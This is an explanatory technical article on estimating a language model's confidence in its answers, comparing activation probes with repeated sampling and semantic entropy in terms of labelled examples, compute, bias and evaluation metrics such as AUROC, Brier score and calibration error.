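# Confidence Probes and Repeated Sampling: Labelled Examples and Compute Needed to Estimate a Language Model's Uncertainty

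## Confidence probes, repeated sampling and their costs

A confidence estimate is a number meant to give the probability that a language model's answer is correct. Software can use it to decide whether to show the answer, look the matter up first, or pass the question to a person. The answer's text is a poor guide to its correctness, since wrong answers often read as fluently as right ones. Confidence probes and repeated sampling are two of several ways to estimate confidence, and their requirements are nearly opposite. A confidence probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. It must first be fitted on questions whose answers have been graded, but then takes very little compute to run. Repeated sampling needs no fitted classifier, but it puts the same question to the model many times to measure how much the answers disagree, so every new question takes extra compute.

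### From a question to an activation

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; here there are about seven. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to each vector: the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on that token alone. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, write the update as

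h(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + att(t, ℓ) + ffn(t, ℓ),

where t counts tokens and ℓ counts layers. The vectors h are the model's activations, also called hidden states. There are a lot of them. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, each vector has 4,096 entries, and Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used 37 layers of activations, counting the one that comes before the first block of the network. That makes about 150,000 numbers for a single token.

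After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the first piece of "Canberra" gets 0.80 and "Sydney" gets 0.15. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Each run is called a forward pass. If the software always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), the answer is "Canberra" every time. Repeated sampling relies on drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities, which usually gives "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney".

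### How a probe turns a vector into a probability

A linear probe takes one activation vector h and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form, and most of the literature uses it or something close. The probe multiplies each entry of h by its own weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b, the bias. The logistic function σ then maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with a three-entry vector h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias 0.1, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the estimated chance of a correct answer is about 77%. A real probe on Qwen3-8B does the same calculation with 4,096 weights, which takes very little compute compared with the billions of operations needed to generate one more token.

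The probe's weights come from labelled examples. Each example pairs the activations for one question with a target value, for instance 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Fitting usually adjusts the weights to reduce the logarithmic loss, which is −ln(p) when the answer was right and −ln(1−p) when it was wrong, where p is the probe's probability that the answer is right. At p = 0.77, the loss is 0.26 for a right answer and 1.47 for a wrong one. Fitting takes little compute because the language model stays fixed.

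Developers also have to choose which vector the probe reads. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes a reading taken before the model generates its answer from one taken after the model has processed the answer. The early reading takes less compute, because a system can decline a question without generating anything. Since there is no answer to grade at that point, the natural target is expected accuracy, the probability that a freshly sampled answer to the question is correct. A later reading can target the correctness of the particular answer the model has processed. Developers must also choose a layer, commonly by trying several on labelled questions they have set aside, which adds to the number of labels needed.

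### How ten answers turn into a score

Suppose the software draws ten answers to the Australian question and gets "Canberra" seven times, "Sydney" twice and "Melbourne" once. The response consistency is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, here 7 out of 10, so the confidence estimate is 0.7. Semantic entropy is a more elaborate score computed from the same answers. It groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Many techniques draw several answers, but *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "sampling-based" only for those that get their uncertainty from the variation among the answers. "Sampling method" has that sense here.

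Repeated sampling assumes that a model which has stored a fact will keep producing it, while a model without the fact will give varying answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the capital of France, where the answers are "Paris" three times in one case and "Naples", "Rome" and "Berlin" in the other. Sampling can miss an error when the model has learned the wrong fact. Ten wrong answers of "Sydney" give a response consistency of 1.0, and drawing another ninety would not reveal the error.

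### Two cheaper signals

A comparison between probes and sampling can mislead if it leaves out methods that need neither many labels nor many answers. One such method uses token probability, the probability the model assigned to the text it produced. If "Canberra" takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.80 and 0.99, the product is 0.79. The model already computes these probabilities as it generates the answer. However, the product shrinks as answers get longer, and the probability of one meaning is split among different wordings, such as "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Developers can partly correct these problems by fitting a small classifier on statistics of the token probabilities, without access to activations. The version in *PARALLAX* (2026) adds about 2 milliseconds per answer.

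The other is verbalized confidence, which involves asking the model how sure it is. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question and its earlier answer and has it choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0), without any reasoning. The reply takes only a few tokens. Yang and colleagues ask for the model's confidence before it answers and invite it to reason about its uncertainty first, which can take as much compute as answering. They also test a hybrid, P(True), which asks the model only for a yes or no on whether it can answer the question correctly, and uses the probability it gives to "Yes" as the estimate.

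Verbalized confidence and response consistency work on any model that returns text. Token probability needs an interface that reports probabilities, and a probe needs the model's activations, which only the developer can access for most commercial models.

Probe studies have not always included strong versions of these alternative methods. According to *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), they commonly compare probes against random directions or surface features of the text, which are easy to beat. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) make a similar criticism in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, and they address it by combining the output-side signals into one baseline and measuring how much the activations add to it. This harder test is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to build a probe.

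### Three ways of scoring confidence

Imagine four answers. Two are right, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two are wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.2.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. There are four pairs of correct and wrong answers here. The correct answer has higher confidence in three pairs and lower confidence in one (0.6 against 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by ten doesn't change it.

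The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and its target, so lower is better. For the four answers it is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. The target can be the correctness of one answer, as here, or expected accuracy, and the choice changes the score. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and the confidence estimate is 0.7. The error is zero against expected accuracy, but it averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 against single answers. Yang and colleagues prove that this gap always equals the variance of correctness across the model's answers, so Brier scores from studies that use different targets cannot be compared directly.

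Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Researchers compute it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of answers in each. With two bins split at 0.5, the lower bin holds one wrong answer at 0.2 confidence, a gap of 0.2. The upper bin holds three answers with mean confidence 0.73, of which two-thirds are right, a gap of 0.07. The weighted average is 0.10. With four equal bins, the same answers give 0.15. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

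A worse problem is that calibration error can be lower for a useless estimator than for a useful one. An estimator that ignores the question and always reports 0.5, the average accuracy on these four answers, has a calibration error of zero, yet nobody could use it to tell a good answer from a bad one. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compare this constant guess with an estimator that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. The second estimator separates right from wrong perfectly but has a calibration error of 0.25.

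| Confidence given to the four answers | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error (two bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (right), 0.7 and 0.2 (wrong) | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 for all | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 if right, 0.25 if wrong | 1.00 | 0.063 | 0.25 |

The Brier score ranks these sensibly because it rewards both well-calibrated probabilities and the separation of easy cases from hard ones. It still has to be compared with a baseline, because a low score on easy questions may mean very little. Always guessing the average accuracy a scores a(1 − a) against single answers, which is 0.25 when half the answers are right but only 0.09 when 90% are.

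Scores that are not probabilities, such as semantic entropy, can be used directly to compute AUROC. The other two metrics require fitting a curve from score to probability, which takes labelled examples. A sampling method therefore also needs some labels if it must produce a calibrated probability. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), whether probes or output-based signals performed better depended on the metric and on whether this curve had been fitted.

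### Four meanings of "cheap"

Papers on confidence estimation often call a method efficient without saying what it saves. It could save at least four things: labelled examples, compute spent offline before use, answers sampled for each question in use, and extra compute for each of those questions. Subramani and colleagues describe their activation-based estimators as "sample-efficient" and "compute-efficient", where the samples are labelled training examples. In the literature on repeated sampling, "sample-efficient" would naturally mean needing fewer answers per question.

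| Method | Labelled examples | Offline compute | Extra answers per question | Extra compute per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Required | Answers and activations for the training questions, then a small fit | None | Less than one token |
| Sampling, ten answers | None for a raw score | None | Nine or ten | Roughly nine or ten answers' worth |
| Token probability | None for a raw score | None | None | Almost none |
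| Verbalized confidence | None for a raw score | None | None | From a few tokens to a full answer's worth |

The number of labelled examples, the number of samples and the amount of compute do not always increase together. Kossen and colleagues train their probes to predict semantic entropy, which requires no reference answers but does require ten sampled answers for every training question. This replaces grading with offline compute. Compute also depends on the length of the samples, so ten long derivations take far more than ten one-word answers.

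Yang and colleagues compare methods only by their recurring cost, because training happens once while inference costs keep accumulating. This is reasonable for a service that answers millions of questions a day, but for a hospital department with a few hundred questions and no graded answers, the one-time cost of grading and training may be most of the total.

### The argument for probes

Kossen and colleagues made an early version of the case in 2024. Sampling methods typically draw five to ten answers, they observed, and a five- to tenfold rise in cost keeps people from using them, whereas a probe brings the overhead close to zero. Spelled out in full, the argument that a developer should fit a probe instead of sampling has five premises:

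1. A small number of labelled examples is enough to fit a good probe.
2. Those labels are affordable.
3. Fitting the probe and running it take little compute.
4. The probe's confidence estimates are no less accurate than those of a sampling method at its usual budget.
5. The probe stays valid on the questions, and the model, that it meets in use.

No single experiment provides evidence on all five premises, so each has to be judged separately. Timing a fitted probe, for instance, doesn't measure the work of labelling its training examples. Even a small set of labels can take a lot of work. A program can check a thousand trivia answers against a key in moments, but checking fifty answers about drug interactions may require a pharmacist.

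Another reason to be wary of the claim that few labels suffice is statistical: a probe has thousands of weights, so it can fit a small training set perfectly whether or not the activations carry any signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which probed for a type of response rather than for correctness, used a probe with 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, enough inputs to guarantee a perfect fit. Only performance on held-out questions is evidence of a signal, and those questions need labels too.

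The claim about accuracy depends on the baseline. A probe that is more accurate than five sampled answers may be less accurate than twenty, and outperforming ten is less impressive if token probability does just as well without extra computation. Subramani and colleagues compare their estimators with raw and recalibrated token probabilities but not with repeated sampling, so their experiments provide evidence on how many labels are needed but not on whether the estimators outperform sampling.

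A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so replacing the model generally means collecting activations and fitting again. New kinds of question may also require new labels. A raw sampling score has no fitted weights to update, though its accuracy can still vary between kinds of question. The offline work of preparing a probe is spread over the questions it handles before it needs refitting. If that number is small, sampling ten answers per question may take fewer resources overall.

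## How many sampled answers an uncertainty estimate needs

Researchers studying semantic entropy usually sample ten answers per question. Fewer are often enough to rank questions from safest to riskiest, but reporting a probability to within ten percentage points may require a hundred.

### From ten answers to an entropy

Response consistency is simple to compute once matching answers have been identified, but identifying them can be difficult. A program can compare numbers or multiple-choice letters directly, but free-text answers with the same meaning rarely match word for word. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), exact matching on five answers gave nearly every question the same score, which made the method's results unstable.

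Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by comparing meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into three steps: sampling answers, grouping them by meaning and calculating the entropy across the groups.

Suppose the question is "Where was Marie Curie born?" The software first draws ten answers at random. A setting called the temperature controls how often unlikely tokens appear. McCabe and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 for these ten answers. They grade a separate answer generated at 0.1, where nearly every token is the model's most likely one.

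Next, a small classifier compares the answers in pairs and predicts whether one entails the other, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be true. "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" entail each other, so they go into one group. "Warsaw" entails "Poland" but not the reverse, so a rule that requires entailment in both directions puts them in separate groups. Suppose this produces six answers meaning Warsaw, three meaning Paris and one meaning Kraków.

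The last step treats each group's share of the answers as a probability p and computes

H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy here is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or about 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

Entropy uses information that response consistency leaves out. Groups of 6 and 4 have the same consistency, 0.6, as groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. If the model's interface reports token probabilities, the software can weight the groups by those probabilities instead of counting answers. McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions track each other closely on average.

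Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a check in both directions, so full grouping takes up to 90 one-way checks. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng et al., 2025) runs its classifier on every ordered pair. The number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of answers, reaching 380 for twenty. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (Cao, Kojima et al., 2026) saves checks by comparing each new answer with only one representative of each existing group. In the Curie example, that takes 24 checks if the groups first appear in order of size. The classifier is much smaller than the language model, so generating the answers usually takes most of the compute. But in *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026), the language-model experiments took 30 to 35 GPU-hours, and grouping the answers then took about three days of continuous running on an ordinary processor.

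### Random error

Ten answers are a small poll of everything the model might say. Let μ be the probability that the model gives a particular answer. If that answer is the only correct one, μ is also the model's expected accuracy on the question. The share of k independent answers that agree with it varies from one batch to the next, with variance

μ(1 − μ) / k.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, and 1.96 standard errors give an approximate 95% margin. At μ = 0.5, where the variance is largest, ten answers give a standard error of √(0.25/10) = 0.158 and a margin of about ±0.31. A model that answers "Warsaw" exactly half the time could easily give that answer three times in one batch of ten and seven times in the next. With a hundred answers, the margin is about ±0.10. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

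| Answers drawn | 95% margin at μ = 0.5 | Chance of missing a meaning with probability 0.05 | Largest possible entropy (nats) | One-way checks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.44 | 77% | 1.61 | 20 |
| 10 | ±0.31 | 60% | 2.30 | 90 |
| 20 | ±0.22 | 36% | 3.00 | 380 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | 0.6% | 4.61 | 9,900 |

Because of these margins, researchers who need an accurate value for each question draw many more than ten answers. Yang and colleagues drew a hundred per question to measure expected accuracy for three models on seven datasets, which took up to 24 hours per dataset on a single GPU. Even then, random error can add as much as 0.0025 to the mean squared error of any confidence estimate compared with the measured value. With ten answers it could add as much as 0.025, enough to hide a real difference between two good methods.

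The margin is smaller when the model gives the same answer most of the time. At μ = 0.9 it is about ±0.19 for ten answers and ±0.06 for a hundred. Ranking questions by μ also takes fewer answers than estimating μ for each one. Even with five answers per question, a question with μ = 0.95 will usually rank above one with μ = 0.4. Small samples mainly misorder questions with intermediate values of μ.

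### Meanings the sample misses

Random error averages out over many questions, but the bias from a small sample does not. A meaning with a probability of 0.05 is missing from a sample of ten answers 60% of the time, and it then adds nothing to the estimated entropy. The estimate is therefore too low on average. When there are only a few meanings and all are fairly common, a standard approximation for the shortfall is (m − 1)/(2k), where m is the true number of meanings and k is the number of sampled answers. With three meanings and ten answers, that is 0.1 nats.

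The shortfall is much larger for open-ended questions. If a model spreads its answers evenly over fifty meanings, the true entropy is ln 50, or 3.91 nats, but the estimate from ten answers can't exceed 2.30. McCabe and colleagues consider a simple model in which the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. Under that model, ten answers miss at least one meaning on average even when there are only five.

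They also measured the bias on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using four question sets. They compared estimates from 5 to 100 answers with a reference value computed from 100 answers and their token probabilities. The plain estimate was too low at the usual sample sizes. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its mean squared error with ten answers ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models, which means a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats on a scale with a maximum of 2.30. The reference value misses some rare meanings, so the true shortfall may be greater.

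Response consistency is also biased, because it always counts the largest group. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. One answer will usually be ahead in any batch of ten, so the average consistency is 0.62 rather than the true 0.5. With a hundred answers, it is 0.54. Small samples therefore make consistency too high and entropy too low, and both errors make the model look more confident than it is.

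### Correcting the counts

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a day's catch. Their classic solution, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the species they caught only once. If s of the k answers share their meaning with no other answer, the estimated probability that the next answer will have a new meaning is s/k. In the Curie example, Kraków is the only answer that appears once, so this "missing mass" is 1/10. Dividing the 3 observed meanings by the remaining 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings. For groups of 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the estimate is 12 meanings instead of 6.

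The estimate fails when all ten answers differ, since it then divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues switch in that case to a count based on the classifier's entailment probabilities, and otherwise take the larger of the two. They use the result to correct the entropy. The correction shrinks each observed share p to q = 0.9p (in the Curie example, if the Good–Turing count is the larger one), then divides each group's contribution by the chance that such a group would appear at all:

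H = −Σ q ln q / (1 − (1 − q)^k).

This raises the entropy from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. On BioASQ the correction cut the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83, and it had the lowest error for every pairing of model and dataset.

SENECA instead starts with a guess at the missing mass. It shrinks the observed shares to make room for that mass, which it spreads evenly over an estimated number of unseen meanings. It then calculates how much mass a sample of the same size should miss under this distribution, and adjusts the guess until the two amounts match. McCabe and Huang tested SENECA with ten draws from each of 72 simulated distributions. For uniform distributions with more than ten outcomes, its average error was 0.49 nats, compared with 1.39 nats for the plain estimate.

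The benefit for detecting wrong answers was much smaller. On five language models and six datasets, SENECA and four other alternatives to the plain estimate all had slightly higher overall AUROC than standard semantic entropy, but they differed from one another by less than 0.001. A variant of SENECA that used the entailment probabilities ranked third among all the methods tested. AUROC measures only the order of the questions, which barely changes when every question's entropy is lowered by a similar amount. No estimator is unbiased in general, but the bias is a smaller problem for ranking questions than its size suggests. It matters more when someone reads the entropy as a quantity.

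Counting meanings often works as well as computing their entropy. EigV, a count based on entailment, treats the answers as a network with stronger links between answers that entail each other, so two partly similar answers count as between one meaning and two. It ranked first in McCabe and Huang's comparison and tied for first in an earlier one by McCabe and colleagues. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 methods on five models. They also found that EigV and Deg, a related measure of average agreement, were the best overall, though results varied with the task and how the models generated answers.

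### Adding information to each answer

Ten counts carry limited information, and methods that add other information have reduced sampling further. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, start from the same groups but treat the true shares as unknown. They represent their belief about the shares as a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over sets of shares) with parameters α + c₁, α + c₂ and so on, where c₁, c₂ and so on are the group counts. The constant α gives some weight to meanings that have not yet appeared. With five possible meanings and α = 0.5, the Curie counts give an expected entropy of about 1.08 nats, close to the ecologists' correction.

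The extra information is the probability of each sampled text. If the model assigned a probability of 0.79 to "Warsaw", then the meaning Warsaw must have a probability of at least 0.79, even if the software has drawn only one answer. The method discards every set of shares that breaks such a limit. It can also keep drawing answers to each question until the posterior variance of the entropy is small enough, so hard questions get more answers than easy ones.

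Ciosek and colleagues tested this with three models on four datasets, using 1,000 prompts for each pairing and 100 generated answers per prompt. On average, their method needed 41% fewer answers to match the AUROC of standard semantic entropy. Averaged over the twelve pairings, its AUROC with two answers was 0.75, against 0.68 for plain counting. With five answers it was 0.78, against 0.76, so the method helps most when few answers are sampled. It also needs a prior belief, estimated offline, about how many distinct meanings a question's answers tend to have. The experiments estimated this from 200 of the 1,000 prompts, which needed sampled answers but no grading.

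Cao and colleagues ask the model to judge its own candidate answers. They take the model's greedy answer, sample a few more, group them all by meaning and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question with "None of the above" as the last option. The confidence estimate is the probability the model assigns to the letter for its greedy answer. Answering this question takes one more pass over a prompt and one generated token.

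The results below are AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on two sets of short factual questions. P(True) here is the probability the model assigns to the answer it has already given being true.

| Method (Cao and colleagues) | TriviaQA, 2 extra answers | TriviaQA, 16 extra | Natural Questions, 2 extra | Natural Questions, 16 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered self-assessment | 0.933 | 0.941 | 0.840 | 0.851 |
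| EigV | 0.802 | 0.877 | 0.768 | 0.818 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.757 | 0.871 | 0.735 | 0.812 |
| P(True), no extra answers | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Token probability, no extra answers | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.763 | 0.763 |

The multiple-choice method with two extra answers beat semantic entropy with sixteen on both datasets. Semantic entropy did not always beat token probability and P(True), which draw no extra answers. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy with sixteen extra answers was still slightly worse than the token probability of the original answer. On Natural Questions, it overtook token probability at four extra answers and P(True) at eight.

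The alternatives help mainly because the model can compare its answer with them. Without them, the method reduces to P(True). Its TriviaQA score with eight extra answers falls from 0.940 to 0.874 if the answers aren't grouped, because the probability is then split among different wordings of the same answer. The method needs access to token probabilities.

Sampling more answers did not always improve the AUROC of semantic entropy. For Gemma-3-27B on Natural Questions, it was 0.725 with two extra answers and 0.710 with sixteen. A developer who doubles the number of sampled answers should check on graded questions that the AUROC has improved.

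### Reasoning models

Extra answers take far more compute when each one contains a long chain of reasoning. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens per answer. They drew ten answers to each question from three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, then repeatedly picked two, five or eight of the ten at random to see how the scores changed. They also prompted each model to output a confidence with each answer, and averaged that confidence over the answers that agreed with the majority.

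| Tasks (Del and colleagues) | Consistency, 2 answers | Consistency, 5 | Consistency, 8 | Verbalized confidence, 1 answer | Verbalized confidence, 8 | Both signals, 2 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.749 |

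Response consistency improved with each increase in the number of sampled answers, but with diminishing returns. In mathematics, going from two answers to five raised AUROC by 0.055, and going from five to eight added 0.033. Outside mathematics, going from five to eight added only about 0.02. Response consistency does poorly with two answers because the score can only be 1.0 if they agree or 0.5 if they don't, which leaves most questions tied with many others.

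Averaging consistency with verbalized confidence breaks those ties. In all three groups of tasks, two answers scored with this average gave better estimates than eight answers scored with either signal alone. The exact weighting made little difference as long as both signals had some weight. Combining the signals helped most when there were few answers, which is also when they were least correlated. For a reasoning model, then, the second answer improves the estimate a lot, while answers three to eight add much less.

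Extended reasoning seems to weaken agreement as a signal. Del and colleagues compared high and low reasoning effort in one model, gpt-oss-20b, at equal token budgets, and agreement was markedly less informative at high effort. They had suggested beforehand that a long chain of thought might explore and discard alternatives internally, leaving less variation between final answers. AIME, a set of competition problems, was the exception to the general pattern. Agreement between two answers had an AUROC of 0.826 there, against 0.664 for a single stated confidence, but the set has only 60 problems and both figures are very uncertain.

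### Wrong answers that never vary

All the methods so far improve the estimate of how the model's answers are distributed, but none measures whether the most common answer is right. If a model always wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital, ten identical answers give 95% confidence that it names Sydney at least 74% of the time. A hundred identical answers raise the 74% to 97% without revealing the error.

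Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these cases in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer was wrong and fifteen more answers, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, all had the same meaning. For each of four models and two question sets, they built two test sets with the same number of errors. In one, all the errors were self-consistent, and in the other, none were. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the test sets without self-consistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on those with them, which is roughly as good as guessing or worse.

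This result follows almost entirely from the definition. If every wrong answer in a test has zero entropy, no right answer can have less, and the best possible AUROC is 0.5. The practical effect depends on how many errors are self-consistent. Tan and colleagues compared nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that pattern continues in newer models, sampling will miss a growing share of the errors that remain. A result from Del and colleagues is consistent with this. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, sampling eight answers instead of two raised the AUROC of consistency only from 0.570 to 0.597. One likely reason is that the model tends to repeat its few mistakes.

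Other signals also did worse on self-consistent errors, but did not fail as completely. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75. Tan and colleagues also trained probes on the same question set, with self-consistent errors among the training examples, and these had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. A second language model can also help, because models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A developer who has the compute for a few more answers may therefore learn more by asking another model than by asking the same one again.

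### The labels that sampling needs

Repeated sampling can rank questions by uncertainty without any graded answers. A team that can check fifty answers a day can review the fifty with the highest entropy, even if it doesn't know what error rate a given entropy corresponds to. Graded answers become necessary when the system has to choose which answers to show without human review, or has to report a probability.

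A method that shows only low-entropy answers needs an entropy threshold. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* used the threshold that maximizes the sum of sensitivity (the share of errors caught) and specificity (the share of right answers let through). Computing either requires labels showing which answers are wrong. The study's probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5 but were trained on labels, so both methods in the comparison used labelled answers.

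The binomial formula also gives the number of labels needed to test a threshold. Suppose a hospital wants to check that at least 90% of the answers it shows are right. If it grades 100 answers that pass the threshold and finds 90 right, the margin of error is about ±0.06. Reducing it to ±0.03 takes nearly 400 graded answers.

Developers can convert entropy H into a probability of being right by fitting p = σ(a − bH), where σ is the logistic function that linear probes use. Zhao and colleagues treat this conversion as a separate problem. With a = 1.5 and b = 2, for example, an entropy of 0 becomes a confidence of 0.82, and the Curie question's entropy of 0.90 becomes a confidence of 0.43. The fitted confidence at zero entropy reflects the average effect of consistent errors, but it doesn't show which unanimous answers are wrong. The curve has only two parameters to fit, compared with thousands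 for a linear probe.

Rescaling entropy to run from 0 to 1 without labels can give poor probabilities even when the entropies rank answers reasonably well. When Cao and colleagues did this for Gemma-3-12B on Natural Questions, the Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 from reporting 0.5 for every question. The same model's entropies had an AUROC of about 0.73.

Response consistency looks more like a probability, but it has the same problem. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's mean expected accuracy was 93.6% on GSM8K and 3.1% on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. With ten answers, consistency is at least 0.1 because the most common answer appears at least once, so on SimpleQA it must overstate the model's expected accuracy on average. The labels have to come from the kind of question the system will be asked.

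Each graded question also needs its own set of sampled answers, so fitting the curve on 100 questions with ten answers each takes 1,000 generated answers. The fit holds only for the sampling settings used to produce it. The largest possible entropy is 2.30 nats with ten answers and 1.61 with five, and a higher temperature makes the answers more varied. A developer who goes from ten answers to five has to refit the curve, but can reuse the old grades and five of the ten stored answers for each question.

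## How many labelled examples a probe needs

A linear probe on Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights but may need far fewer labelled examples. In several experiments, similar probes ranked answers usefully after training on 25 to 200 examples. However, the training data in most of those experiments included plenty of wrong answers, and some experiments used thousands of additional labels to choose which layer to probe.

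### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a probe's performance on held-out test questions against the number of labelled examples used to train it. To measure one, researchers train the probe on a random subset of their labelled examples and score it on a fixed test set. They repeat this with other subsets of the same size, because one draw of 25 examples can give a much better probe than another. A method is sample-efficient if its curve rises early, which can mean that it needs few labels either to beat a baseline or to come close to its own best performance. Meeting these two criteria can take very different numbers of labels.

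Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, measured a probe's learning curves on six open models. The probe reads the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt and predicts whether the model needs a tool, such as a calculator or a lookup service, to complete a task. They labelled each task by having the model answer without tools and recording whether it succeeded, so the probe in effect predicts whether an unaided answer will be right. They tested it on 2,250 tasks.

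| AUROC by number of labels (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 labels | 0.813 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.887 | 0.823 | 0.826 |
| 225 labels | 0.872 | 0.926 | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.885 | 0.908 |
| 450 labels | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.942 | 0.914 | 0.916 |
| 675 labels | 0.888 | 0.943 | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
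| 900 labels | 0.894 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.936 |

With 90 labels, AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.89. More than half of the improvement between 90 and 900 labels came by 225, and AUROC was still rising slightly at 900. These tasks may be easier to tell apart than ordinary questions, because the benchmark by design mixes trivial ones, such as naming the capital of France, with impossible ones about invented entities. Within a single difficulty level, the fully trained probes still had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.96, so they weren't only detecting the level. But each level contains fifteen kinds of task, and detecting the kind could also raise a probe's AUROC.

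*Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) reports a flatter learning curve for a detector of hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. The detector's AUROC is 0.936 with 50 examples of each class, 0.956 with 500 and 0.969 with about 2,400.

### Why a probe can have more weights than labels

A probe with 4,096 weights can fit 100 labelled examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, so developers need a fitting procedure that favours solutions likely to generalize.

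Probes are usually trained with regularization, which penalizes large weights. L2 regularization adds λ(w₁² + w₂² + …) to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength, so training produces large weights only where they reduce the loss substantially. The penalty also restricts the direction of the weight vector w. The best w is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so 100 examples leave at most 100 independent directions instead of 4,096. Among those, the penalty suppresses the directions in which activations vary least. When λ is very large, w points from the average activation for wrong answers to the average for right ones. A developer can compute this "difference-of-means" probe without iterative fitting.

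Sun and colleagues fitted probes to the joined activations of all layers, which gave between 59,392 and 663,552 inputs for only 900 labels, an extreme ratio. Yet changing the penalty λ from 10 to 10,000 altered AUROC by no more than about 0.02 for any of the six models. Even a weak penalty of λ = 1 gave an AUROC of 0.915 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.936 at the best setting.

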